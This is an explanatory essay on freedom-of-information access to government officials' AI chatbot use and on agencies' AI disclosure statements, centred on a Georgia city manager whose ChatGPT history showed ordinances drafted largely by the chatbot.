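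Australian federal agencies each publish a statement about their use of AI instead of a list of systems. The unofficial site APS AI Tracker follows changes in these statements. According to its *Department of Social Services*, the government's standard requires each statement to cover eight items, including why the agency uses AI, the kinds of use, and whether the public deals with the AI directly. The standard does not require agencies to name their tools, but the department names several, including Copilot and the transcription service Otter AI. It also discloses that staff use AI to summarise documents and transcribe phone calls.

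In September 2026 the department added a more specific disclosure, that it uses AI to convert scanned and handwritten applications to the National Redress Scheme into machine-readable text. The scheme compensates survivors of child sexual abuse in institutions. Staff must check the converted text against the original before making any decision. From this disclosure, applicants can learn where the process uses AI and what check should follow. The department's internal register of AI uses, which might contain the same level of detail about Copilot, was still in development.

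The education department's statement now discloses more about AI's role in decisions. In April 2026 the department ruled out using AI for automated decision-making. By October it said only that AI does not make final decisions and acknowledged that AI supports decision-making, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education*. The October version also names the department's Copilot tools. But it replaced an explicit reference to record-keeping under the Archives Act with a general one to managing information, and the April rewrite had already removed examples such as sorting correspondence and reviewing legal material. Anthropic's Claude models write the tracker's notes on these changes, so it is safer to compare the two versions before relying on a particular change.

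### Asking for a list that does not exist

In June 2026 somebody asked the New Zealand government for a list of the generative AI and automated decision-making tools in use across the public service. The Public Service Commission's reply, *Official Information Request* (2026), refused this part of the request because no such list existed. The GDDA, the government's digital agency, also held no impact assessments for these tools and no definitive list of the AI products available to staff. It had three surveys of agencies' AI use, but none gave results on advice to ministers. Individual agencies may have their own lists, so a requester could ask each of them.

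The requester also wanted to know whether officials had used AI in their own advice to the minister and whether they had disclosed it to the minister. The commission answered that the GDDA does not routinely disclose specific uses, because it expects staff to use AI widely. This is a reasonable argument against putting the same disclosure on every briefing. But the requester also asked whether anyone had checked the quotations, statistics and legal citations against their sources. That question is more useful, because a minister would benefit from the answer even if every briefing involved AI.

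Britain's Ministry of Defence gave a similar answer in November 2026. According to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), the ministry does not centrally track this use and leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates, which is the signatory view in practice. The ministry has a better excuse than New Zealand's digital agency. Finding every document that AI helped to write would take an enormous amount of work, whereas a government can list most of its approved tools from its software contracts.

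Without central tracking, a request can also fail even when the information exists. British law lets a government department refuse a request if finding the information would take more than about 24 hours of staff time. If a department had to ask 1,000 officials to check their chat histories, and each took two minutes, the search would take about 33 hours. A request about one document and the five people who worked on it would be much harder to refuse, but the requester would need some reason to suspect that document.

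### Asking for the prompts

Britain's information regulator, the ICO, advises in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that when staff use AI for work, freedom of information law covers both the prompts and the output if the public body holds them. If the AI tool stores past conversations, the body must search it when a request covers them. The body should move official information from the tool into its main records system and set a period for keeping it. It can't withhold AI output just because the output is wrong, but it can explain that it may be inaccurate.

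The guidance fits how journalists already use the law. johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts*, a repost of an article from April 2025, explains that the law also covers official business in private email, WhatsApp and Signal. By the same reasoning, it covers a caseworker's use of a personal chatbot account for Mrs Pell's appeal. Mrs Pell would normally make her own request under data protection law, because a freedom of information release is open to everyone and her file contains medical details. A journalist could request the standard prompts that caseworkers use on appeals, which needn't identify any claimant.

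By September 2026, no US court had published a ruling on whether records laws cover officials' chatbot conversations, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). The lawyer Steve Zansberg, who wrote the article, expects courts to treat chats as they have treated earlier technologies such as text messages. A court would first ask whether the conversation is a record under the relevant law, then whether an exemption lets the government withhold it.

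Public bodies have answered such requests differently. Texas's transport department released many ChatGPT conversations in 2025. The federal housing department refused to release the prompts and replies it had used in making policy, citing an exemption for deliberation, which protects advice and discussion before a decision. Colorado Springs refused a television station's request for its mayor's chats, citing a similar exemption and another for work prepared for elected officials.

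The usual argument for the deliberation exemption is that officials won't speak frankly if the public can read everything they write. An official typing a prompt may need that protection, even though the chatbot doesn't. She may want to test a bad idea or admit that she doesn't understand the rule. But the frankest prompts can also be the best evidence of the chatbot's influence on a decision. If Mrs Pell's caseworker had asked for the strongest reasons to refuse the appeal, readers would learn far more from that request than from the polished letter.

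American courts usually make agencies release purely factual material even if it informed a decision, but summaries are a harder case. In *Montrose Chemical v. Train* (1974), a federal appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency withhold summaries of evidence that staff had prepared for its head, because choosing which facts to include was part of the agency's deliberation. An agency could make the same argument about an AI summary. A requester could reply that no official chose the facts, so releasing the summary would reveal nothing about how officials think.

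### When the agency has nothing to release

A right to records covers only those that exist when the request arrives. If Mrs Pell's agency deletes Copilot chats after 30 days and she asks for them after six months, it can truthfully reply that it has none. In Britain it is an offence to destroy a requested record to prevent its release, but routine deletion before a request is usually lawful. Archive rules therefore matter more here than access rights. Under the Australian archive's guidance, the agency should have kept a summary it relied on, but the American memo might have let it delete the summary once the letter was finished.

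If the caseworker used a private account, the agency can search her work mailbox but not the ChatGPT app on her phone. It has to ask her, and if she says there is nothing there, it will probably pass that answer on. So if the agency replies that it holds no records, Mrs Pell can't tell from the letter whether nobody used AI, somebody used it and the chat no longer exists, or the chat is on a phone nobody searched.

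The *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines*, from the City of San José in California, require staff to create a separate account for city work, to keep public records apart from personal ones, and to record each use of generative AI on a form. The separate account is probably the more useful rule, because the city can still search it when an employee forgets the form. Neither rule helps much if an employee deliberately uses a personal account.

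Labelling rules can fail too, as two radio and television stations found when they requested ChatGPT logs from cities in Washington state and received thousands of pages. In Everett, a staff member had uploaded a draft law on tenant protections and asked what policy questions the city should consider, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition reports that in Bellingham, half of a letter in which the mayor asked state authorities for funds for a Native American tribe had come word for word from ChatGPT.

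Washington State's IT department issued guidelines in 2023 under which AI-generated content should be labeled with the model, the exact prompt and the name of the person who reviewed it, according to a copy of the story on the website of APTA, the public transport association. Range Media's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* reports that none of the records the reporters reviewed had a disclosure. The guidelines were for state employees, so city staff may not have thought they applied. The public learned about the AI text only because ChatGPT had saved the conversations and the cities released them.

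### Kingsland, Georgia

The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people. In the autumn of 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for chatbot conversations that had helped produce laws. Some refused, citing legal privileges, and many were still searching when Transformer published his *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) in November. A handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager since 2014, sent an export of his whole ChatGPT history, which contained 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

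That is more than 50 sessions a month from one official, whom a survey would count once. Spell often does work that a larger city would give to a lawyer, a grant writer or a press officer. He told Hsieh that ChatGPT let him hand off grunt work and spend more time on construction projects. He used a free account with limited access to OpenAI's best models.

On 23 December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT data centre rules proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and asked it to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute and went on to write and edit most of the ordinance, including its preamble and its standards for water, noise and generator testing. The council passed it on 9 March 2026 by three votes to none, with one member absent. Before the vote, a council member praised the work and said they didn't know who had put it together.

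The ordinance confined large data centres to light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial zone, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). The council also passed it without a public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that this ordinance may not have needed one.

Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. Spell learned about the missing hearing in April, at a meeting with a local river conservation group. Later that day, while writing the group an email, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". The businessman withdrew his request in May, after the commander of a nearby naval submarine base urged the city to hold off.

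In a public notice that month, Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and staff proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). Spell also recommended a moratorium on data centres, according to The Current GA's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026). The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026).

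This may offer some support for the signatory view. The city objected in May on grounds of procedure and the ordinance's fit with its zoning rules, six months before Hsieh's article appeared. People who cared about the river and the land also noticed that something was wrong without reading any prompts. But the ordinance was public and had organised opponents, while only Mrs Pell reads a refusal letter sent to her, and she can't see the summary behind it.

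Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance and that the city will use ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). He did not tell the council about ChatGPT's role before it voted, and the city had no written AI policy. The council passed an anti-discrimination policy four days after ChatGPT wrote it from a single prompt, with only the contact details changed. Some ChatGPT sessions were as short as three minutes before the text went onto the council's agenda.

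The institute contrasts those short sessions with Spell's claim of human review. The sessions are weaker evidence than they look, because ChatGPT's history shows how long he spent in the chat but not how long he spent reading the result elsewhere. He had almost eleven weeks between the first draft of the data centre ordinance and the vote. The heavy industrial zone error is better evidence, since any review that compared the ordinance with the city's code should have caught it. Some review evidently took place, but it missed an error that a planner could have found in a few minutes.

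### Did ChatGPT change Kingsland's laws?

The export proves that Spell used ChatGPT, and comparing it with the city code proves that much of the text carried over. ChatGPT's influence is harder to establish. Spell already wanted data centre rules and had chosen DeKalb's as his model before he opened ChatGPT. Without it, he might have adapted them by hand, and the reference to a heavy industrial zone could still have come from DeKalb's text. He might also have skipped the hearing. Or he might have paid a lawyer who would have raised both problems, or put the job off.

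An ordinance on backflow, which is water running the wrong way through pipes and contaminating the supply, gives a stronger sign of influence. According to Raw Story, ChatGPT offered to expand a draft into a complete ordinance, then to add a resolution setting fees and a guide for staff, and Spell replied only "yes" to each offer. Within two weeks the city had adopted the package almost unchanged. It included a $25 annual registration fee that the city's water superintendent says should have been a one-time charge. Downing reports that the superintendent didn't recognise another of the fees.

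Here the chatbot seems to have supplied some of the substance as well as the wording. The prompts can't rule out that Spell was already planning a fee resolution. But if the superintendent is right, the amount people owed each year came from a draft and not from anyone who ran the water system. An AI-text detector could have flagged the ordinance as machine-written without revealing any of this. The chatbot's offers and Spell's replies show which ideas were his and which he merely accepted, and they survive only because ChatGPT saved the conversation.

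The Kingsland export doesn't show how common this is. It came from Spell, the only official in Hsieh's search who handed over everything, and he may use ChatGPT more than most officials or mind less who knows about it. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies AI in local government at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that she sees public employees using AI output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions. That suggests Spell isn't unique, but it doesn't give a rate.

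To estimate how often officials use AI when working on local laws, researchers could choose 100 laws at random from many cities and request any AI conversations behind each. They would have to report cities that refused or had deleted the chats separately, rather than count them as not having used AI. If 20 cities released chats, 30 credibly showed that nobody had used AI, and 50 gave no usable answer, the true share that used AI could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Better record-keeping would narrow that range much more than sending extra requests.

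Publicity may widen the gap between officials who disclose their chats and those who don't. Spell's openness brought him national news coverage, much of it about a single clumsy prompt, while officials who refused or sent a few screenshots attracted almost no attention. A city manager who reads the story could reasonably conclude that deleting old chats before anyone asks is safer. Retention rules would have to come first, because people can't use a records law to obtain a conversation that an official has already lawfully deleted.
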